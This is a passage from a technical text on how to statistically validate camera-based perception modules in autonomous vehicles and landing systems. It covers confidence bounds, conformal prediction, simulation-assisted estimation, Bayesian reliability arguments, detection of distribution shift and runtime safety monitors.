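The correlation is rarely known in advance, but a tester can avoid needing it by treating each run as one test. The share of passing frames in a run is a number between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of such numbers, with n as the number of runs. In the 30 simulated landings, 29,590 of roughly 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract. If every frame were independent, the true conformance would be above 97.9% with 95% confidence. Treating each landing as one test lowers this bound to 76%. The lower bound is pessimistic, but the total of 410 violations does not show whether they were spread evenly across the landings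 or came mostly from one or two. Runs can also depend on one another. Twenty drives on one foggy morning share the same fog, so the day may be the right unit.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model dependence by adding a second unknown to the overall failure rate, the probability that the next execution fails if the last one did. If this probability is 95%, failures last 20 frames on average. A long clean recording is then weaker evidence of a low failure rate, because the failing frames would come in a few clumps that the recording could easily miss. When the calculation uses both quantities, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 frames takes about 60,000 consecutive clean frames instead of 2,995. That is only 50 minutes of driving, and this kind of model does not account for the weather staying the same throughout.

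In their work on safety monitors for cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also assume that decisions are independent. They concede that this is "only approximate, at best", since successive decisions may be linked.

### Contracts fitted to the test data

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the contract to exist before the tester draws the sample. Li and colleagues instead chose the contract's radius so that at least 91% of the sample fell inside it (the 90% target plus the 1% margin), and applied the bound to that same sample. A contract tuned to certain images usually fits them better than it fits new ones. In the extreme case, a contract that listed every pair in the sample would score 100% on that sample and close to zero on other data.

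The effect on the landing result is probably small, because a simple curve cannot adapt much to 40,000 points, but the formula no longer guarantees the result. If the contract comes from a list of K candidates fixed in advance, dividing δ by K restores the guarantee. For 1,000 candidates, this doubles the required sample to 69,078. This correction does not apply directly to a continuous radius, which has infinitely many possible values. The simplest remedy is then to fit the contract on one sample and draw a fresh one for the bound. In a simulator, the second sample only takes more computing time. With field images, the tester has to reserve whole drives from the start.

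Another solution is conformal prediction, which uses data to choose a tolerance with a guaranteed minimum probability of covering the error on a new image. It needs a calibration set of images with ground truth that were not used to train the module. The calibration images and the new image must also be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence. Suppose the tester measures the module's error on 999 calibration images and sorts the errors. If the error on a new image is added to the list, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. A tolerance equal to the 900th smallest calibration error will therefore cover the new error with a probability of at least 90%.

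*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to runway detectors. A later stage of the landing system crops the image to the detector's box and looks for the runway's corners inside it, so the box has to contain the whole runway. Two YOLO detectors scored above 96 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but only 0.77 and 1.31 when a box also had to enclose the runway completely.

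Zouzou and colleagues measured how far the runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box, and used these overhangs to decide how far to move the sides outwards. They aimed for the enlarged box to contain the whole runway in 70% of cases, which left 30% for errors, or 7.5% for each side. With 1,000 calibration images, each side would move by its 926th smallest overhang. In the experiment the sides moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average, and the new boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and the method of enlargement. They think the results exceeded 70% because splitting the errors between the sides counts an image twice if two sides fail.

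A landing system would need much more than 70%. For 99.9%, each side may fail on only 1 image in 4,000, so the calibration set needs at least 3,999 images. With exactly 3,999, the tolerance is the largest overhang in the set. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. A detector could contain the runway in 99% of clear images and 40% of dusk images and still meet a 70% target if dusk is rare. The calibration images also have to match the conditions of use, which Zouzou and colleagues list as a limitation.

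For a perception contract, a tester could fit the contract's shape on one set of images and use a second set to choose its size by rank. Only the proof about the whole system can establish whether the vehicle can tolerate errors of that size. If the vehicle can't, the module has to improve.

### From single estimates to whole runs

The theorem requires 100% conformance, so even an exact measurement of 90% would leave a gap in the safety argument. Li and colleagues' calculation of where the aircraft could go does not cover what happens after an estimate falls outside the contract, whether the error is slightly too large or half the length of the runway.

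At 98.6% conformance, an average landing of 1,000 frames includes about 14 estimates that violate the contract. If these violations occurred independently, only about one landing in a million would have none, so the theorem would apply to almost no complete landings. Even so, all 30 simulated landings were safe. The 1.4% violation rate is also not the probability of an accident, because 14 estimates just outside the contract may be harmless, while one far outside it near the ground may be dangerous.

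A tester can connect the theorem to a probability by counting a run as a pass only if every estimate in it satisfies the contract. The theorem's proof goes step by step, so it holds for any run that passes, provided the other assumptions are true. The share of unsafe runs therefore can't be higher than the share of runs with a violation. By the zero-failure rule, after 299 runs with no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 run in 100 contains one. For fewer than 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 such runs. The runs have to be independent, but the frames within a run may depend on each other in any way.

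This test is far stricter than a target of 90%. A module that violates its contract 14 times per landing fails it, even if every landing is safe. Engineers can then improve the module, look for a wider contract that still preserves the invariant, or prove a stronger result about the controller, such as that it can recover from five bad estimates in a row if the error stays below a certain size. With that result, the tester would count runs with more than five bad estimates in a row, or with larger errors, as failures.

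### Weighting deliberately chosen cases

Testers who have collected extra images of rare conditions can correct the raw failure rate by testing each condition separately and weighting each result by how often that condition occurs in use.

| Conditions | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% | 10% | 0.100% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
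| All | 100% | | 0.199% |

If half the test images show rare conditions and half show ordinary ones, the unweighted failure rate is 5.05%, twenty-five times the rate in use. The tester can correct for this by weighting each image by its condition's share of use divided by that condition's share of the test set. Each rare image then has a weight of 0.02 and each ordinary one a weight of 1.98.

The ordinary images largely determine how precise the result is. With 1,000 images of each kind, the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.099 percentage points, almost exactly the same as for 2,000 images drawn at random. Nearly all of this error comes from the ordinary conditions, where a single failure changes the estimate by 0.099 points. With 175 rare and 1,825 ordinary images, the standard error falls to 0.077 points. But the even split gives engineers about 100 failures in rare conditions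 to study, compared with about two in a random sample.

The tester also needs evidence for the weights. If the rare conditions turn out to make up 3% of use, the overall rate is 0.397%, about double, even with the same test results. Conditions with no test images can cause a larger error. If snow makes up 0.5% of use and the tester has no images of it, the overall rate could be up to half a percentage point higher than calculated, which is more than the calculated rate of 0.199% itself. A cautious tester adds that half point or has snow removed from the operating domain.

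Weighting only works if the tester knows how likely each image was to enter the test set. The tester knows this for a random sample of dusk drives, but not for images from a guided search, which are included because the module nearly failed on similar ones. The tester can use those images to identify which conditions need their own row in the table. To estimate the failure rate for such a row, the tester has to draw new images at random from within that condition.

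### Combining many synthetic results with a few field results

A tester may have 100 field images of a condition and be able to render thousands more. Pooling the two sets would let the simulator's errors outweigh the field results. A technique called control variates uses the synthetic results only to correct for luck in the choice of field images.

The invented example of 1,000 matched pairs shows how this works. Suppose 100 of those pairs had low sun. The module failed on 12 of the real images and 12 of the copies, with 9 failures in common. The tester now renders another 1,900 low-sun scenes, chosen at random in the same way as the first 100, and the module fails on 9% of them. The copies of the original 100 scenes had a failure rate of 12%, so those scenes were probably harder than average, and the real failure rate of 12% is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

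12% − β × (12% − 9%).

The factor β depends on how closely the real and synthetic results agree. Here it is 0.68, which gives an estimate of 10.0%. If the simulator made every scene harder by the same amount, both synthetic rates would rise but their difference would stay the same, so a constant error in the simulator does not change the estimate.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance of this estimate for the best choice of β. With n pairs, k extra synthetic results and a correlation of ρ between the real and synthetic results, the variance is that of the field results alone multiplied by

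1 − ρ² × k / (k + n).

In the low-sun example, ρ is 0.72, and the 1,900 synthetic images lower the standard error from 3.2 to 2.3 percentage points, about as much as 95 additional real images would. For all 1,000 pairs, ρ is only 0.16, and even an unlimited number of synthetic images would help no more than 26 additional real ones. The method helps only if the module tends to fail on the same scenes in both versions, however well the averages agree.

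Luo and colleagues compared real drives with reconstructions of the same scenes in an internal simulator. One quantity they compared was the smallest distance to another vehicle at intersections. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulated drives, and the correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995. Using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, so the 138 real drives were as informative as 807 would have been without it.

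For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real tracking error from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to about 0.62 and reduced the variance by 6% in total. The paper equates this with 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the pairs used to train the model. Based on the variances alone, the gain is equivalent to about 6% more real tests.

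These quantities are averages of distances and speeds, which a good simulator can reproduce closely. Rare violations of a contract are harder to reproduce, because a slight difference in a shadow can decide whether the module fails. A tester can improve the correlation by using the contract's margin on the synthetic image instead of its pass or fail verdict, since the margin distinguishes a narrow pass from a clear one. Luo and colleagues state that their theory covers only averages, not worst cases, and assumes independent samples from the conditions of use. Images from a guided search do not meet this assumption. Luo and colleagues suggest that weighting might extend the method to deliberately chosen scenes, but leave this to future work.

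Prediction-powered inference is a related technique that uses synthetic labels instead of synthetic images. Luo and colleagues mention that other researchers have used it to reduce the cost of human labels when evaluating language models. For a pedestrian detector, a large, slow model could label 100,000 field images, and people could label 1,000 of them. Suppose the detector misses 4.0% of pedestrians in the full set according to the automatic labels. On the 1,000 images, it misses 4.2% according to the automatic labels and 5.1% according to the human ones. The tester adds this 0.9-point difference to the 4.0% and reports 4.9%. All the images are real, so a simulator's faults cannot affect the estimate, but the human labels have to be right, and the 1,000 images have to be a random sample of the full set.

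### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are far too strict for any of these methods to verify. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long one would have to test a flight-control program whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, the program fails about once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure would still be weak evidence about the rate.

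They also considered the common practice of finding a fault, repairing it and predicting the next failure rate from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take 340,000 years. Retraining a vision module on its failures has the same problem, since each round leaves rarer failures that take longer to find, and there is no guarantee that the trend will continue.

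Faster tests help in principle. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing. But a vision module that processes twenty images a second would have to process about 2 × 10^14 images without a failure to support a limit of one failure in a billion hours. A renderer that produced a million independent images per second would take almost seven years to generate that many, and the result would apply only to simulated images. Field tests could not establish that the simulator was accurate enough to support that limit either.

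Another idea is to combine two modules. If each fails on 1 image in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 image in a million. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates. To confirm the one-in-a-million rate directly, a tester would need to run the pair on about 3 million images without both modules failing on the same one, and combining modules was meant to avoid that much testing.

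Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), where they wrote that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

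### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of tests needed by using what an assessor already knows. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. The prior matters most when there are few or no failures. If an assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, after n tests without a failure the chance that the next n will also have none is only about 50%. A more favourable prior gives a higher probability, but it can easily contain unjustified assumptions.

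Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, require a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal", plus a lower limit on the rate that is physically achievable. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. For a test without failures, that prior assumes that the rate is either exactly at the goal g, with probability a, or just above the limit p that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

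a(1 − g)^n / [a(1 − g)^n + (1 − a)(1 − p)^n].

Each clean test makes the higher rate less plausible, so the second term in the denominator shrinks faster than the first. The table shows how many clean tests are needed to reach 95% confidence when the goal is a hundred times stricter than the claim. The fatality column uses the 2013 US rate for human drivers, about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

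| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean tests to claim 1 in 1,000 | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-failure rule) | 2,995 | 275 million |
| 10% | 5,191 | 476 million |
| 50% | 2,973 | 273 million |
| 90% | 755 | 69 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing needed to a quarter of what the ordinary rule requires, while weak prior confidence raises it above that rule's requirement. No amount of testing supports a claim that the rate is lower than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that it is.

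Above all, the 90% needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars whose learned components are backed up by simple conventional safety systems, which engineers can verify by established methods. A vision module on its own lacks that verified backup. Simulation results can help justify the figure, as the paper suggests, but then the confidence depends on how well the simulator matches the camera. The method therefore seems better suited to a whole vehicle with an independent emergency brake than to the module alone.

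In newer work, Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when records are too coarse, using the example of a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish the two kinds of error. They find that such logs can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the lane-keeping car, the corresponding precaution is to store the ground truth and the estimate for every image as well as the verdict. Salako and Muhammad's analysis does not include uncertainty about the ground truth.

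## Checking that the result still holds in deployment

A test result applies to one module with one camera under stated conditions. Its confidence bounds assume that the images in deployment come from the same distribution as the test images. A new camera, repainted lane markings or the first snow can change the images, and retraining changes how the module responds to them. Engineers call a difference between test and deployment conditions a distribution shift.

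A change too small for anyone to notice can make the result fail in deployment. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) worked with a drone that uses a camera to locate its landing pad. They trained a small network to draw a region around each estimate that should contain the pad's true position. With the camera settings from training, the region missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. They then increased only the number of images the camera software holds in its buffer, which makes each image slightly out of date. With five images buffered instead of one, the region missed in 11.05% of measurements, although any single image would have looked normal. The 0.19% is doubtful because the paper mentions only about 300 measurements per test, and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. But the miss rate rose at every step from one image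 to five.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the causes of shifts and the ways to detect them. Fog, darkness or a failing sensor makes familiar objects look different, and a backup sensor or image-cleaning software may help. Neither helps a pedestrian detector trained on summer images when people put on winter coats. If a dog runs onto the road and the module has no category for dogs, it cannot give a correct answer.

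### Which tests to repeat

Most changes invalidate only part of the evidence.

| Change | Work to repeat | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained module | All image tests | The proof about the controller and contract |
| New camera, lens or mounting position | Field tests, the comparison of real and simulated images, and synthetic tests with the new camera's properties | The proof about the controller and contract |
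| Repainted markings or a new road surface | Field and synthetic tests for the affected roads | The proof, and results for unchanged roads |
| New region, season or weather in the operating domain | Tests of the new conditions, alone and combined with the old ones | Results for the old conditions |
| Different mix of conditions already tested | Only the calculation of the overall failure rate, with new weights | Results for each condition |
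| New controller, tyres or load | The proof and the search for a contract | Stored pairs of ground truth and estimate |

In the last case, the tester can apply the new contract to the stored pairs without recording new images. But a new controller may take the car into positions that the old tests rarely included, and the tester needs new images for those positions.

A retrained module can have a lower overall failure rate and still fail on scenes that the old version handled. The tester should therefore run both versions on the same images and inspect every new failure. To test a new camera, the tester can mount it beside the old one and record the same drives with both, so that differences in traffic and weather don't obscure the camera's effect.

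Many shifts in conditions have no set date, so the operator can't schedule a retest for them. Lenses get scratched, paint wears away and trees grow over signs. The operator needs a way to detect these changes.

### Comparing a new environment with the old one

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that calculates a safety guarantee in one environment and then estimates how likely that guarantee is to hold in another. In the main experiment, a simulated agent starts in the corner of a square 12 units wide and has to get within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in under 100 steps, without touching the two walls beyond the target. The agent knows its own position exactly, but its estimate of the target's position contains random errors, which shrink as it approaches.

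Peper and colleagues first measure the errors. They divide the square into 576 cells, collect 200 estimates in each, and sort the estimates into bins. They give each bin's probability a confidence interval instead of a single value. In their second task, for example, each cell has 100 estimates and 11 bins. If 20 estimates fall into one bin, its interval runs from about 10% to 33%, with 95% confidence that all 11 intervals in the cell are correct.

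The worst-case safety calculation first uses the controller and the equations of motion to determine which cells the agent could enter next for each combination of position and estimate. PRISM, a standard verification program, then finds the combination of next cells and probabilities within the intervals that makes success least likely. By this calculation, the agent succeeds in at least 69% of runs from the corner and at least 84% from (7.5, 7.5).

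These bounds are very conservative, since all 1,000 simulated runs in each of four data sets succeeded. They also depend strongly on cell size. In a separate comparison, the bound rose from 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide to 99.98% with cells half a unit wide. The paper does not explain why the 69% figure, which also came from half-unit cells, differs from the 99.98%.

The last step checks whether the old intervals still hold in a new environment. The researchers record pairs of ground truth and estimate there and count the estimates in each bin again. For each cell, they first treat every possible set of bin probabilities as equally likely, then update this distribution with the counts and draw many sets of probabilities from it. The cell's score is the share of these sets in which every probability falls inside its old interval. The environment's score is the median of the cell scores.

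Suppose the worst-case calculation gives a minimum success rate of 58%, and the new environment scores 0.70. The method then gives 70% confidence that at least 58% of runs in the new environment will succeed. The 70% is the confidence that the environments match, and the 58% is the minimum success rate if they do. If they don't match, the method gives no guarantee, so the guaranteed chance of success on the next run is only 0.70 × 0.58, or about 41%.

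Peper and colleagues created shifted environments by adding a constant error to the estimates of the target's position. The table shows the four unchanged data sets and three of the ten shifted ones. The calculated minimum success rate was 58%.

| Size of the shift | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.70 | 17.6% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but this was an easy test. The researchers counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below 58%. They excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not classify them conclusively. Even the smallest shift they kept is larger than the radius of the target zone, and it halved the success rate. An operator would most like a warning about smaller changes, but the experiment does not show what scores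 those would produce.

The median is a weak summary for a safety argument because up to half the cells can score below it, even zero. If glare spoiled the estimates in 40% of the cells and didn't affect the others, the median might hardly change. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data get very low scores, which would determine the minimum. But their theorem requires the new environment to fit the intervals in every cell, so a median of 0.70 does not establish the 70% in the guarantee. Even the lowest cell score would overstate the chance that all the cells fit. If each of 576 cells had an independent 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be only 0.3%.

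As published, the algorithm gives no interval to an error that never occurs in a cell's data, so the calculation can treat that error as impossible. An error that occurs in 1% of estimates has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200. The intervals also have both upper and lower limits, so a new environment with smaller errors can fall outside them too. A low score therefore indicates a difference, which may be an improvement.

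The shifts in this experiment were changes to numbers, not images. The second task, in which a simulated car must climb a hill, uses a vision module and noisy images, but the paper reports scores only for the unchanged noise level. The task also required about 100,000 images, 100 for each of 1,008 combinations of position and speed, which would be hard to collect on a road. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that checking each cell separately uses data inefficiently.

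For a module with a perception contract, an operator can run a simpler check by measuring how often estimates in the new environment violate the contract. This needs far fewer images because it does not require an error distribution for every cell, and smaller errors generally help the module pass.

### Monitoring against the contract

An operator can also monitor the contract continuously by comparing each estimate with the ground truth as the vehicle drives, but Miao and colleagues point out that a vehicle in ordinary use does not have the ground truth. If every car carried an instrument accurate enough to provide it, the controller could use that instrument instead of the camera. Contract monitoring is therefore practical mainly on instrumented routes, such as a bus line where one vehicle in the fleet carries a corrected satellite receiver.

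Such a monitor can reveal a problem before it affects the vehicle's behaviour. Suppose the lane-keeping car is 1.10 m left of centre and points 7 degrees towards the centre. The module gets the distance right but estimates the heading as 18 degrees. By the steering equations, the car still moves closer to its ideal state at 2.5 m/s, with V falling from 1.107 to 1.105. At 3.0 m/s, the same estimate raises V to 1.109, which breaks the invariant. A contract for the whole speed range has to reject this estimate even if the car is driving slowly.

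The operator needs a rule for deciding how many violations indicate a change. Suppose 1 run in 100 contained a violation during testing, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1 in 10. An alarm after two or more violating runs out of 29 would detect that rise 80% of the time. If nothing had changed, the alarm would go off about 3% of the time. These figures assume independent runs, so the 29 runs should be spread over several days.

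Instrumented vehicles provide evidence only about the roads they drive on. For other roads, the operator can record images and have people or slower software label them later. Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating such evaluations periodically, because performance can decline as conditions change.

### Monitors that work without ground truth

Without ground truth, a monitor has to infer from other signs that an estimate may be wrong. Some monitors examine the image, often with an autoencoder that measures how familiar it is, as in the validators for synthetic images. This can detect fog or a dirty lens, but the autoencoder and the module may have difficulty with different images.

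Other monitors compare the outputs of neurons in the module's network with those recorded during training. One such monitor for lidar, *TRIM* (2026), tracks these outputs over several frames to detect missed objects, and did better than a comparable monitor that used one frame at a time. Monitors can also check the module's output, for instance by looking for a detected car that disappears and reappears in successive frames. A second sensor can check a distance, though a simple one is little help in deciding whether an object is a pedestrian.

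The European aviation regulator, EASA, also distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that landing systems still lack the third kind of monitoring. An image can look normal and the output can have high confidence even when the internal features the module usually relies on are absent. The paper proposes discarding the estimate in that case.

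A monitor's performance is measured by the share of bad estimates it misses and the share of good estimates it rejects. A common benchmark measure fixes the second rate at 5%. Suppose a monitor then catches 95% of bad estimates, and the module violates its contract on 1 image in 1,000. Out of 100,000 images, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 violations and raises 4,995 false alarms. About 98% of its alarms are false, so a driver would soon ignore them.

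Published rates often come from an easier problem than detecting the module's errors. Many studies mix images from two unrelated collections and test whether the monitor can tell them apart. But unusual images do not always cause errors, and modules also fail on ordinary images. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues cites their own earlier benchmark, in which most monitors of this type missed many actual errors and raised many false alarms, but it gives no percentages. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found further flaws in the standard benchmark for object detectors. Some images that were supposed to contain no familiar objects included people, and in one set the detector reported no objects in up to 59% of the images.

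Newer studies report false alarms in more useful ways, though few of their figures concern camera estimates. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses microphones to detect approaching vehicles that the camera can't see yet. It detected 88% of them, with 107 false alarms per hour of hazard-free recording, or one every 34 seconds. An older method detected every vehicle but gave 350 false alarms per hour. The recordings contained only about six minutes without a hazard, so the new method's false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 19 to 214 per hour. *EvoEye* (2026) compares monitors for Apollo, an open-source driving system, at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. At twenty images a second, a 1% rate would mean 720 false alarms per hour if it applied to each image separately.

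The harm an alarm can cause depends on how the vehicle responds. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a driver is dangerous when there is little time to react, and that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. They recommend testing the whole system with and without the monitor, and measuring both the accidents it prevents and the trips it needlessly interrupts. In one aircraft-taxiing study they describe, a combination of four monitors prevented every runway departure in the experimental data.

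For a module that estimates a distance, the perception contract defines which estimates count as bad. Before relying on a monitor elsewhere, a tester can run it on field images with ground truth and count the contract violations it misses.

### Acting on an uncertain estimate

A vehicle can respond to uncertainty without stopping. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing car that reduces its throttle in steps as its network's predictions become less certain. More elaborate methods calculate which true states could have produced an estimate and choose an action that suits those states. This calculation inverts the perception contract, which gives the acceptable estimates for a known true state. Li and colleagues say that computing the inverse is the main challenge in using contracts while a system runs. Both of the following methods learn it from data.

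The network that Sun and colleagues trained for their drone is an inverse perception contract. It takes the drone's state and the estimated position of the landing pad, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. They trained it on 5,000 measurements with known ground truth, penalising ellipsoids that missed the true position. They also penalised large ellipsoids, because one as big as the room would always contain the true position but wouldn't be useful.

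The drone had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high above the pad. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in that box, the drone flew to a point above the ellipsoid's centre, at the height of its top, and switched off. Otherwise, it flew towards the ellipsoid, stopped at its surface and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 trials, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate failed in 9.

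This is a clear improvement, although ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The drone located a printed marker with conventional software and got its own position from motion capture, so the experiment did not test a learned vision module. Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the network's error rate, assuming independent training samples. With about 10,000 network parameters and 5,000 samples, one term in that limit is roughly 17 times the ratio of two other constants. If that ratio is above about 0.06, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Any guarantee would apply only to the training distribution. When the camera buffer changed, the network received no information about the delay, so it could not enlarge its ellipsoids to allow for it.

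Miao and colleagues apply the same idea to a simulated car that follows another. As described earlier, their network lists possible true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest. A state is riskier when the car is closer to the vehicle ahead or the lane edge, or turned further out of line. The network is Bayesian, meaning here that its parameters are random, so they produce the list by running it repeatedly on the same estimate and getting a different state each time. The researchers trained the network on 80% of about 5,000 pairs of ground truth and estimate, collected in three hours of simulated driving under 20 weather settings.

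The method is safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the list always contains the true state, and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the list did not always contain the true state. The results varied greatly with the steering method, even though the vision modules and weather were the same.

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by the correction |
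|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The third assumption is reasonable for braking, since a command that is safe with a car 10 m ahead is also safe with one 20 m ahead. It can fail for steering. Suppose the list contains one state 0.9 m left of centre and another 0.8 m right. The method treats the first as riskier and steers right, which moves the car further from the centre if it is actually on the right. An engineer could add a check that slows the car down when the list includes states on both sides of the lane.

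Assuming more uncertainty than necessary can also reduce safety. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) studied a planner that balances lane keeping against progress and distance from other road users. When the stated uncertainty was too high, the planner could prioritize lane keeping so much that it no longer kept a safe distance from other road users.
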